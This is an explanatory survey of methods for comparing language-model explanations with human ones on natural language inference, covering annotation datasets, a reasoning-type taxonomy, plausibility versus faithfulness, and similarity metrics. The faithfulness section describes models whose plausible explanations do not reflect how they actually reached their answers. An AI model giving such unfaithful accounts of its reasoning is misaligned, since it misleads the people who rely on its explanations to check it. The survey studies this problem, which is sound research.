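# Evaluating whether model-generated explanations match human reasoning explanations

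## Kinds of explanation and what it means for them to match

A person who sorts texts into categories can usually give a reason for each decision, and a language model can write one too. Researchers compare the two to find out how similar they are, and whether any similarity is evidence of how the model reached its answer. Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which an annotator or a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither is the case.

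"Follows" is used here in its everyday sense, which is looser than in formal logic. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs by showing online workers a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and asking for three more captions, one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. They tied both sentences to one scene because whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean"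 if both are about the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. Two careful readers can therefore disagree because they made different assumptions, and we can't tell from their labels alone what those assumptions were.

Human explanations can be highlights or free text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, uses the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard", which are labeled a contradiction. A highlight marks the input words that serve as evidence, in this case perhaps "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation could be "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which supplies a fact that readers of the highlight would have to guess. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that, in general, marked evidence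 does not show how it leads to the label. Two people can also highlight the same words for different reasons. *LITEX* (2025), which introduced a taxonomy of eight reasoning types for NLI explanations, describes a pair where two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

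### What the model has in front of it

Researchers use several procedures to produce what they call a model's explanation, and these differ in what the model receives before it writes. Here x is the premise and hypothesis together, y is a label and z is an explanation.

In the simplest procedure, a researcher gives the model a sentence pair x and a label y and asks for a reason. The model then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y), the probability of each possible explanation given the pair and the label. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, did this for all three labels of every pair, asking the models to list every possible explanation for each. The same model thus wrote reasons for entailment, neutral and contradiction on the same two sentences, though it would have given at most one of those labels itself. The model's own answer depends on p(y | x), the probability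 of each label given only the pair, which this procedure does not measure. Two models could write identical explanations for every supplied label and still give opposite labels when none is supplied. An explanation of a supplied label therefore shows only how well a model can argue for that label. The model may also invent a case for a label that has none, a risk that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, raise against the whole approach.

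The term "self-explanation" refers to a model's explanation of its own answer, but it is sometimes used for explanations of answers the model did not give. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) chose items the model had got wrong as worked examples for prompts. They had the model write new explanations of the correct labels and still called these self-explanations. That was reasonable for their purpose, but each explanation justifies a label the model had not given. People can also be asked to explain labels they did not choose. The annotators of e-SNLI, a large collection of human explanations, received the label along with the sentence pair, while *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) had people explain labels they had picked themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that someone who doubts a supplied label may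 only guess at its justification.

In the predict-then-explain order, the model first produces its own label, ŷ, from p(ŷ | x), and then an explanation from p(z | x, ŷ), using the notation of Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The explanation is then at least about the answer the model gave. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *e-SNLI* (2018). It labelled sentence pairs about as accurately as the same system without explanations (83.96% against 84.01%), but in a hand check of the first hundred test items, only 34.68% of the explanations given with correct labels were correct.

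Camburu and colleagues also tried the reverse order. One network generated an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second predicted the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.71% in the best version, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%, though part of that rise came from a better architecture and from tuning the system for its explanations. The design is attractive because the second network receives only the explanation, so its prediction has to depend on it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, doubt that this suits reasoning tasks, because the first network must implicitly select a label before it can explain it, and an explanation often makes little sense without the question. When they gave the predictor the question as well as a human-written explanation, accuracy rose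 by about 6 and 12 points on two versions of a commonsense quiz, but by only 1 point on NLI.

Current models usually generate a reasoning trace r, also called a chain of thought, from p(r | x), and then answer from p(ŷ | x, r). Because the model still has x when it answers, it doesn't have to rely on the trace. Asking a model to explain itself can also change its predictions (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*), so the answer under study may differ from the one the model would have given without the request.

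Researchers can get highlights in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can ask the model to list the important words, which makes the highlight itself generated text. Or they can compute an importance score for each word, for example by deleting the word and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) studied highlights that three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters produced when asked. The highlighted words agreed well with human assessments but did not reliably describe the models' decisions fully and accurately.

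### Four senses of "match"

When a model and a person explain the same label, their explanations might match in wording. Researchers usually use the term "similarity" for how close a model's explanation is to a human-written reference explanation in words, grammar or meaning. Similarity is easy to compute, but it can mislead in both directions. Two sentences from *LITEX*, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" and "Tall and short are not the same", share most of their important words. The taxonomy still puts them under different reasoning types, because the first relies on a logical conflict and the second only on a contrast in word meaning. Two people can also make the same point in sentences that share almost no words.

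One way to compare the reasons themselves is by reasoning type. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measure agreement on the label, the reasoning type and the text of the explanation separately, because annotators can agree on one and differ on another. In one of their examples, two annotators both reason that the premise does not mention something, but one concludes neutral and the other contradiction. Two explanations of the same type can also give different reasons, so that someone could accept one and reject the other. For a premise about a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts, and the hypothesis that the person is near the coconuts, *LITEX* classifies two human explanations as inferential knowledge (knowledge of norms and of what usually goes with what). One is that a person near coconuts would likely be outdoors, and the other is that being with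 a pile on the ground means being near it.

Both comparisons so far pair one explanation with another. If five people explaining a label give three different reasons, a model might closely reproduce one of those reasons ten times and never produce the other two. Its similarity to the nearest reference would be high, but its coverage, the share of the human range that its explanations span, would be low. Evaluators with only one reference cannot detect this failure, and they may also mark a model down for giving a good reason that differs from the reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this complaint about the usual evaluations, particularly for ambiguous or subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

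The most ambitious claim is that the model and the person reached the answer by the same process. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) illustrates a direct test. People and models read everyday scenarios about cause and effect and chose the likelier of two continuations. The researchers then disturbed neurons inside the models and measured how much less the models resembled people. Neurons that encode the specific content of a scenario had a disproportionate effect. This evidence comes from choices and internal activity. Inferring the process from written explanations requires two further assumptions, that the model's explanation is true of the model and that the person's explanation is true of the person. The second can't be taken for granted, since human explanations typically give only part of the mechanism. Even identical explanations would therefore leave open whether the processes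 behind them were alike.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its answer. Many researchers measure plausibility by agreement with human evidence, such as the overlap between the text a model highlights and the text a person highlights. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning. These versions of plausibility are close but not the same, because an explanation can persuade readers without resembling anything an annotator wrote.

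An invented example shows how the two properties combine. The premise is "A man is reading a newspaper on a bench", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction. Two models both predict this label. Model A bases its answer on the fact that a man can't read and sleep at the same time, and would change it if the premise said only that he was lying on the bench. Model B returns "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", whatever the premise. This shortcut is realistic. Camburu and colleagues mention earlier work in which "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and a model given only the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy.

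If model A writes "Nobody can read and sleep at the same time", its explanation is plausible and faithful. If model B writes the same sentence, the explanation is equally plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't describe how model B reached its answer. If model B instead writes "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'", the explanation is faithful but implausible, because a sensible reader wouldn't accept the presence of a word as a reason. If model B writes "Benches are usually made of wood", the explanation is implausible and unfaithful, because it convinces nobody and has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

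Models A and B give the same plausible sentence, so any similarity score, reasoning type or human rating based on the text must also be the same for both. Only their behaviour on other inputs, or their internals, can distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

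Explanations can become less faithful as they become more similar to human ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change. Guiding the models with rationales brought the edits closer to human evidence but made them less faithful.

### Why researchers make the comparison

How much it matters whether explanations describe the model's own processing depends on what they are for. Human explanations are far more expensive to collect than labels, so Chen, Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether model explanations could replace them when estimating how a large group of people would label a pair of sentences. For that purpose, the explanations need sound reasons and a human-like range, but they don't need to describe the model's own processing. A second motive is to understand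 disagreement. Hong and colleagues found annotators who gave different labels but similar explanations, which suggests that they read the sentences in much the same way and disagreed only about the label. The reasons and their range are what matter most for this purpose too.

When people use explanations to check a model, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Self-explanations can still help with checking. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that for the best models, they corrected about a third of the mistakes that an observer model otherwise made in predicting the explained model's behaviour. But that result came from comparing the explanations with what the models went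 on to do, and comparing them with human explanations could not have shown it.

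## Human explanations as the standard: how much people differ

Researchers who score a model's explanation against a human one must first decide whose explanation to use. For NLI, they often use e-SNLI, LiveNLI or VariErr, three English datasets of free-text explanations. Annotators for e-SNLI explained labels they were given, while those for LiveNLI and VariErr explained labels they had chosen themselves. In all three, people who agreed on a label often gave different reasons for it, so a model can look more or less human depending on whose explanation it is compared with.

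### Collecting the explanations

Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by hiring 6,325 online workers to explain the labels of sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues had collected. Each worker saw the premise, hypothesis and label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. The explanation also had to contain other words, because a good reason has to connect the key words. The instructions asked for sentences that make sense without the sentence pair, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women". Workers wrote one explanation for each pair in the training set and three for each pair in the validation and test sets.

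In e-SNLI, the rules for highlighting depended on the label. Workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one word in the premise for an entailment. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, so neutral highlights never include words from the premise, even if the worker relied on them.

Some workers filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so Camburu and colleagues had the 11% of explanations that closely resembled a template rewritten. They checked 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. Workers explaining an entailment often gave only one of several necessary points. When the premise contained nearly the whole hypothesis, they tended to just repeat it.

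LiveNLI is much smaller, with 1,415 explanations for 122 items from MNLI, a broad-coverage NLI dataset. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* describes how 48 native speakers of English wrote the explanations, with at least ten people annotating each item. The original five annotators had disagreed about the label on all but 12 of these items. Each new annotator decided whether the hypothesis was most likely true, most likely false or could be either, and could choose more than one answer. They then explained every answer they had chosen and highlighted the relevant words. They were instructed to give new information and avoid vague remarks, such as calling a statement ambiguous without giving its possible meanings.

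In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate legitimate disagreement from mistakes. Their four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They labelled 500 MNLI items that had divided earlier annotators and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, for a total of 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

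VariErr can serve as a human reference because its four annotators wrote the explanations. The dataset's own paper is clear on this, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, describes the explanations in the same way. Hong and colleagues call them "model-generated" in one sentence, but say in the next paragraph that the same people supplied the labels and the explanations.

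### Explaining a given label and explaining one's own

In e-SNLI, the workers who explained the labels were not the people who had assigned them, so their explanations give reasons a label could be right but don't show why anyone chose it. A worker who would have answered "neutral" still had to defend "entailment" if that was the label shown. All the explanations of a pair defend the same label, so e-SNLI can show how reasons vary for one label but not how different reasons lead people to different labels.

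LiveNLI and VariErr avoid this problem by asking the person who chose the label to explain it, and researchers call such explanations "ecologically valid". Experts' guesses are a poor substitute for these explanations. Two linguists categorised the likely causes of disagreement in 110 of the LiveNLI items before anyone had collected explanations for them. A LiveNLI researcher later recategorised the items using the annotators' explanations, but agreement with the linguists was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the gap may come from changes to the categories, including a new one for cases where annotators had answered different questions about the same sentence. For example, one hypothesis was that a commentator has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged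 whether the stance explained it. Such differences appeared in 28 of the 122 items.

LiveNLI annotators also gave sensible reasons for labels that none of the original annotators had chosen. In one example, the premise says some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis says thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators chose neutral, but some LiveNLI annotators chose entailment, and one explained that museums generally attract many visitors. A collection like e-SNLI, which starts from a single fixed label, would have missed that interpretation.

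Explaining one's own label doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Six LiveNLI responses came from people who had misread the sentences. In VariErr's second round, annotators stood by 88.57% of their own explanations and rejected or were unsure about the other 221. In one item, the premise says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. Annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, so some may have been persuaded by a better argument rather than noticing a mistake. Even after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that no annotator still defended, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so most of the disagreement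 was not careless error.

### Eight types of reason

To compare reasons across thousands of explanations, researchers need a way to sort them. *LITEX* proposes eight types, each with a guiding question for the annotator. The table gives the questions in plain words, with examples from e-SNLI.

| Type | Guiding question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Does the explanation depend on two expressions referring to the same person or thing? | A naked man rides a bike, so "A person biking" is true, because the person biking is the naked man. |
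| Syntactic | Does it point to a change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning? | Two women walk along a street in a downtown area, so "The women were walking downtown" is true, because it rephrases the premise. |
| Semantic | Does it depend on related word meanings, such as synonyms, opposites or a category and its members? | A man wears a red plaid hat, so "A man in a hat" is true, because a red plaid hat is a type of hat. |
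| Pragmatic | Does it depend on what a sentence implies or presupposes beyond its literal words? | A girl takes off her shoes and eats candy, so she is eating while barefoot, because taking off her shoes makes her barefoot. |
| Absence of mention | Does it point out that the premise leaves something unmentioned? | A man stands in front of a railing. The railing may or may not be by a frozen lake, because the premise says nothing about a lake. |
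| Logical structure conflict | Does it appeal to a logical constraint or conflict, such as two things that exclude each other? | Five girls and two guys cross an overpass, so a hypothesis about three men is false, because "Three is not two." |
| Factual knowledge | Does it depend on everyday facts that most people know? | People get drunk at a house party. They may or may not be beside a pool, because "Not all houses have swimming pools." |
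| Inferential knowledge | Does it depend on norms, customs or what usually causes or accompanies what? | A girl wears a blue dress. She may or may not be a flower girl at a wedding, because the dress doesn't imply it. |

Factual and inferential knowledge draw on information outside the two sentences, while the other six types are supposed to rely on the text alone. Similar types are easy to confuse. In the pair described earlier, "Tall and short are not the same" is semantic, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is a logical structure conflict. Like the first of these, "Three is not two" only states that two things differ, but it counts as a logical structure conflict, apparently because the taxonomy treats conflicting numbers as a matter of logic.

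Another pair of examples from *LITEX* is even closer. *LITEX* classifies the explanation "Not all people are males" as factual knowledge, and the explanation that a person in a purple shirt could be a man or a woman as absence of mention. Both say that a premise about "a person" leaves that person's sex open. Explanations of different types can therefore give much the same reason.

### Whether annotators can apply the types

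One trained annotator applied the taxonomy to 1,002 e-SNLI items with three explanations each. Some explanations contained more than one inference, and splitting these raised the total from 3,006 to 3,108. The annotator assigned exactly one type to each resulting explanation.

To find out whether another person would assign the same types, a second annotator joined the first on a separate set of 201 explanations. The two agreed on 89.1% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because a few types are very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

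κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator assigned types at random while keeping the same overall mix. The result was 0.862, which is high and implies a chance agreement of about 21%.

The annotators had trouble separating some explanation types, which the overall figure doesn't show. One annotator called 23 explanations factual knowledge, and the other agreed on only 15 of them, mostly because factual and inferential knowledge are hard to tell apart. One annotator used the semantic type 14 times and the other agreed on 9, with some confusion between semantic and syntactic. The sample contained no coreference explanations, so it can't show whether people apply that type consistently.

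*LITEX* also tests automatic classifiers, which could spare researchers from sorting thousands of model explanations by hand. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on half of the annotated explanations and matched the annotator's type for 70.2% of the other half. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, reached 58.3% when given descriptions of the types and two examples of each. Always answering "inferential knowledge" would have scored 31.3%, slightly more than the older GPT-3.5 (30.5%).

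BERT had an advantage in this comparison because it could learn the habits of the annotator whose labels were the answer key. It still never correctly identified a coreference explanation. With error rates of 30% or more, these classifiers are too unreliable to detect small differences between the types of explanation that people and models use.

### How often people give different reasons for the same label

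Of the 1,002 items, 613 (61.2%) received more than one type of explanation, even though all the workers who explained an item were defending the same label. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. The instructions may have contributed to the differences between labels, because workers had to justify every new part of an entailed hypothesis but only one element of a neutral or contradictory one.

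The 613 figure probably overstates the variation between people. Splitting added 102 explanations, and two parts of one person's explanation could have received different types. Even if this produced the second type in 102 separate items, the other 511, about half of all items, would still show people reasoning in different ways. Inconsistent use of the categories could explain some of those. But counting types also misses some variation, because two explanations of the same type can give different reasons.

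LiveNLI gives a much lower figure, with 16 cases of within-label variation, or about 13%. The researchers counted only explanations that differed greatly, by focusing on different parts of the sentences or making different assumptions, whereas the *LITEX* figure includes any difference in type. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that LiveNLI's annotators thought more alike. In one LiveNLI item, a speaker says that they are sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker names winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. Someone could accept the first argument and find the second far-fetched.

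People's explanations also differ in wording. For pairs with three explanations, Camburu and colleagues compared the third with the other two using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, and got only 22.51. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) considers automatic scoring against e-SNLI unreliable because the wording varies so much, and notes that researchers instead manually compare 50 to 100 randomly drawn explanations with a system's.

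### Agreement on highlights

People choose highlights from a fixed set of words, which could make highlights a firmer standard. *LITEX* includes a small study in which two new annotators highlighted words for 201 e-SNLI items. It measured their agreement by intersection over union, the number of words both people marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. If each person marks four words and three are the same, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

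The new annotators scored 0.889 with each other. Against the original e-SNLI highlights, one scored 0.659 and the other 0.712. The new annotators were given the sentences, the label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported that explanation. Their score of 0.889 therefore shows that people can agree on which words support a given reason, but not that they would pick the same words if they had to think of the reason themselves. The original workers highlighted words before writing their explanations and followed the label-specific rules, which may explain part of the lower agreement with them.

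Those rules can also distort conclusions about reasoning. *LITEX* reports that explanations based on absence of mention have very few highlighted words in the premise, and links this to their focus on new material in the hypothesis. But most of these explanations belong to neutral pairs, where e-SNLI workers weren't allowed to highlight the premise, so the rule alone would produce the same result.

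Even if annotators highlighted exactly the same words, their reasons could differ. In the example about the seasons, both annotators could have highlighted "sick of winter" and "sick of summer". One annotator's reasoning relies only on the fact that winter and summer are different seasons, while the other's relies on an assumption, which neither sentence states, about what people who dislike winter tend to like.

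### Personal habits of reasoning

Explanations could differ because some sentences invite several arguments, or because each annotator tends to argue in a particular way. To look for such habits, Hong and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and all 1,933 from VariErr. One annotator sorted the explanations, and a second independently sorted 100 from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr, a little lower than on e-SNLI.

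Hong and colleagues compared the four VariErr annotators with four LiveNLI annotators who had 115 items in common. On these items, one LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. The second annotator used syntactic explanations 22% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for the other three. In VariErr, one annotator pointed to missing information in 44% of explanations and used inferential knowledge in 14%. For another, the figures were 28% and 30%.

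These habits don't simply follow from a preference for certain labels. Absence-of-mention explanations go mostly with neutral labels, yet in VariErr the annotator with the highest share of neutral labels (59%) had the lowest share of these explanations (28%). A reference explanation from one person therefore reflects that person's style of argument, and some researchers now train models to imitate individual annotators.

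The most common type of explanation also differs between datasets. It is inferential knowledge in e-SNLI and LiveNLI, but absence of mention in VariErr. The datasets have different items, annotators and instructions, so the cause is unclear. A model's explanations could match the human proportions of types in one dataset but not in another.

### Does sharing a reason predict sharing a label?

Hong and colleagues also examined how agreement on types relates to agreement on labels. For each pair of annotators they calculated two conditional kappas, where T stands for the type and L for the label:

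- κ(T | L) measures agreement on the type, using only items where both people chose the same label.
- κ(L | T) measures agreement on the label, using only items where both people gave the same type of reason.

κ(L | T) was higher in both datasets. People usually chose the same label when they gave the same type of reason, but they often gave different types of reason for the same label. Hong and colleagues conclude that people differ mostly in their reasoning rather than in how they get from a reason to a label.

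That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the categories make this result more likely. There are eight explanation types and only three labels, and some types nearly determine the label. Two people who both say that the premise doesn't mention something have probably both chosen neutral, but two people who both choose neutral may have done so for different reasons, one pointing to missing information and the other to what people normally do. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't remove this link between type and label. The conclusion also depends on Hong and colleagues' working assumption that people reason first and choose a label afterwards. An explanation could just as well be a justification that someone thought of after choosing.

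Agreement on a label is weak evidence that two people had the same reason. One item in both LiveNLI and VariErr concerns an author's hunches about agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Eight annotators, four from each dataset, split evenly between neutral and contradiction, but three of the four in LiveNLI chose contradiction and three of the four in VariErr chose neutral. Of the three LiveNLI annotators who chose contradiction, two argued that an author who writes about a topic or offers evidence probably has realistic ideas. The third said only that the premise didn't call the hunches unrealistic.

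### The same person with different evidence

A person's reason can also change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) uses 225 sentence pairs originally labelled neutral, whose premises were photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, explaining their label each time. Because the same people did both, differences between annotators can't account for changes in the reasons.

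The researchers compared explanations for the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed between caption and photograph. With five people per item, this gave 850 pairs of explanations.

| Change from caption to photograph | Pairs of explanations |
|---|---|
| Label and reason both changed | 414 |
| Label and reason both stayed the same | 234 |
| Label stayed the same, reason changed | 157 |
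| Label changed, reason stayed the same | 14 |

The remaining pairs were too brief or generic to classify. One researcher sorted all 850, and a second sorted 101 of them, with agreement between the two at a kappa of 0.74, so the line between new and reworded reasons was somewhat uncertain. Among the people who kept their label, 40% gave a different reason. One annotator read a caption about a girl and rejected the hypothesis because she was playing rather than learning a new program. After seeing the photograph, the annotator rejected it again, this time because her parents weren't there.

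The study shows that a person can keep the same label but change their reason for it after seeing new evidence, in this case a photograph. A researcher who tests a model on a slightly altered input therefore can't assume that the old human explanation still applies just because the label does. The study doesn't show that people change their reasons when they read the same sentences twice.

### Limits of human explanations

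In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan questions whether people can give valid explanations, arguing that being able to label something doesn't mean being able to explain it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Similarly, people know they shouldn't slap a stranger but may struggle to explain why using a moral theory. Separately, people may also misreport their own reasoning.

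People also leave out steps, and for an easy NLI pair there may seem to be nothing to add. One e-SNLI worker, explaining why men who appear to be at a festival are attending a festival, wrote "The men are attending the festival." Another, explaining why bikers on a stone road with spectators are on a stone road, wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. The label is correct, but the explanation supports a different conclusion. A model that gave a clear and relevant reason for either pair would score poorly against these references.

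Human explanations also depend on how the request is worded. Tan compares two studies of movie reviews. One asked annotators to mark the most important words that would persuade someone to see the film, and the other asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. Both produce highlights for a positive review, but training or scoring a model on one set holds it to a different standard than using the other. Instructions for the NLI datasets differ too, since LiveNLI asked for new information and e-SNLI told workers to build their explanations from highlighted words.

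Tan's strongest argument is that people can produce explanations for incorrect labels, so an explanation is not necessarily valid. VariErr supports this, because its annotators wrote reasons for labels that they later rejected. But NLI is a relatively favourable case for human explanations because its labels record human judgements, whereas people may be unable to work out the answers at all in a task such as predicting how popular a message will become. Tan also accepts that incomplete explanations can be useful, provided researchers study what people tend to leave out.

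### What a single reference can stand for

A single human explanation is evidence that at least one person, under particular instructions, thought a reason was worth giving for a label. If a model gives the same reason, its argument is one that a person also made. We learn much less if the model gives a different reason, because another person might have done so too.

Hong and colleagues found that when all four annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations had the same type 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. If a model explained labels just as another annotator would, its explanations could therefore differ in type from a single reference explanation 24% to 38% of the time. Some of those mismatches would come from sorting explanations into types inconsistently rather than from different reasons, but a researcher who counted every mismatch as a failure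 would hold the model to a standard that people don't meet.

A single reference explanation also can't show which reason is most common, or how many others people would accept. That takes several explanations per item, preferably with a check like VariErr's second round to remove those their own writers no longer defend. Such data are scarce. The e-SNLI test set has three explanations per pair, all for one fixed label, and VariErr has four annotators. LiveNLI has at least ten people per item, but only 122 items.

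## Measuring how similar two explanations are

Researchers who use human explanations as references need a score for how similar a model's explanation is to them. Most of these scores come from machine translation and summarisation, where evaluators compare a system's output with human-written text. The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists two of them, BLEU and ROUGE, among the main scores for written explanations.

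### Shared words

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, studied how much people's texts vary in translation, text simplification, storytelling and dialogue, and later studies of NLI explanations borrowed their scores. They define the distance between two texts as the number of n-grams without a match, divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a similarity, which is how Fernandez (2024), a member of the team, presents it:

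S_n(a, b) = 2m / (N_a + N_b)

Here N_a and N_b are the numbers of n-grams in texts a and b, and m is the number of matches. Each match counts twice because it accounts for one n-gram in each text. Suppose a is the model's explanation and b is the reference. Then precision is m / N_a, the share of the model's n-grams that match, and recall is m / N_b, the share of the reference's. The similarity equals F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

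The pair from *LITEX* that illustrated two different reasoning types was "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" and "Tall and short are not the same". The sentences have 12 and 7 words and share five ("tall", "and", "short", "the" and "same"). Their score for single words, or unigrams, is therefore 2 × 5 / (12 + 7) = 0.53.

"Three is not two" explains why two guys can't be three men. Someone else could make the same point by writing "The number of men does not match the number of guys". These sentences have 4 and 11 words and share only "not", so the score is 2 × 1 / (4 + 11) = 0.13. This pair gives the same reason but scores a quarter as high as the pair that gives different types of reason.

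| Score | "Tall and short" pair (different types of reason) | "Three is not two" pair (same reason) |
|---|---|---|
| Word unigrams | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Word bigrams (n = 2) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Word trigrams (n = 3) | 0.13 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| BLEU, without smoothing | 0 | 0 |

To compare grammar instead of vocabulary, Giulianelli and colleagues replace each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and apply the same formula. "Winter is not summer" and "Lunch is not dinner" have the same sequence of parts of speech, so they score 1 for every n, though only half their words match. Part-of-speech unigrams don't distinguish texts well, because most English sentences use the same few parts of speech. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen and colleagues compared the human explanations of each VariErr item with one another. The average similarity was 0.753 for part-of-speech unigrams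 but 0.140 for trigrams.

BLEU combines runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

Here p_n is the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with matches counted for each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs there. BP is a brevity penalty, which keeps a model from scoring well by writing only a few words that are likely to match. It equals 1 if the model's text (length c) is longer than the reference (length r), and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For a 7-word explanation and a 12-word reference, the penalty cuts the score by about half.

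Because BLEU multiplies the four shares, a single zero makes the whole score zero. The "tall and short" sentences have no run of four words in common, so their BLEU is 0 despite the five shared words. Many programs replace zeros with small positive values (smoothing), but they do so in different ways, which makes BLEU scores for individual explanations hard to compare across studies. The problem is smaller when researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before multiplying.

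ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If that list has L words and the texts have N_a and N_b words, the F1 version of the score is 2L / (N_a + N_b). In both worked examples the shared words appear in the same order, so ROUGE-L equals the unigram score. "The man follows the dog" and "The dog follows the man" contain the same words, so their unigram score is 1, but their longest common subsequence is "the follows the", so their ROUGE-L is 0.6.

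### Similar meanings in different words

Embeddings offer a way to recognise that "guys" and "men" are related. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

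BERTScore applies this measure word by word. Each word gets an embedding that depends on its context, and each word in one text is paired with the most similar word in the other:

- Precision P is the average, over the words of the model's explanation, of the highest cosine with any word of the reference.
- Recall R is the average, over the words of the reference, of the highest cosine with any word of the model's explanation.
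- BERTScore is usually the F1 of the two, 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose that "biker" and "cyclist" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and that the other words in "A biker rides" and "A cyclist rides" match perfectly. BERTScore would be (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.93, while the unigram score is 0.67.

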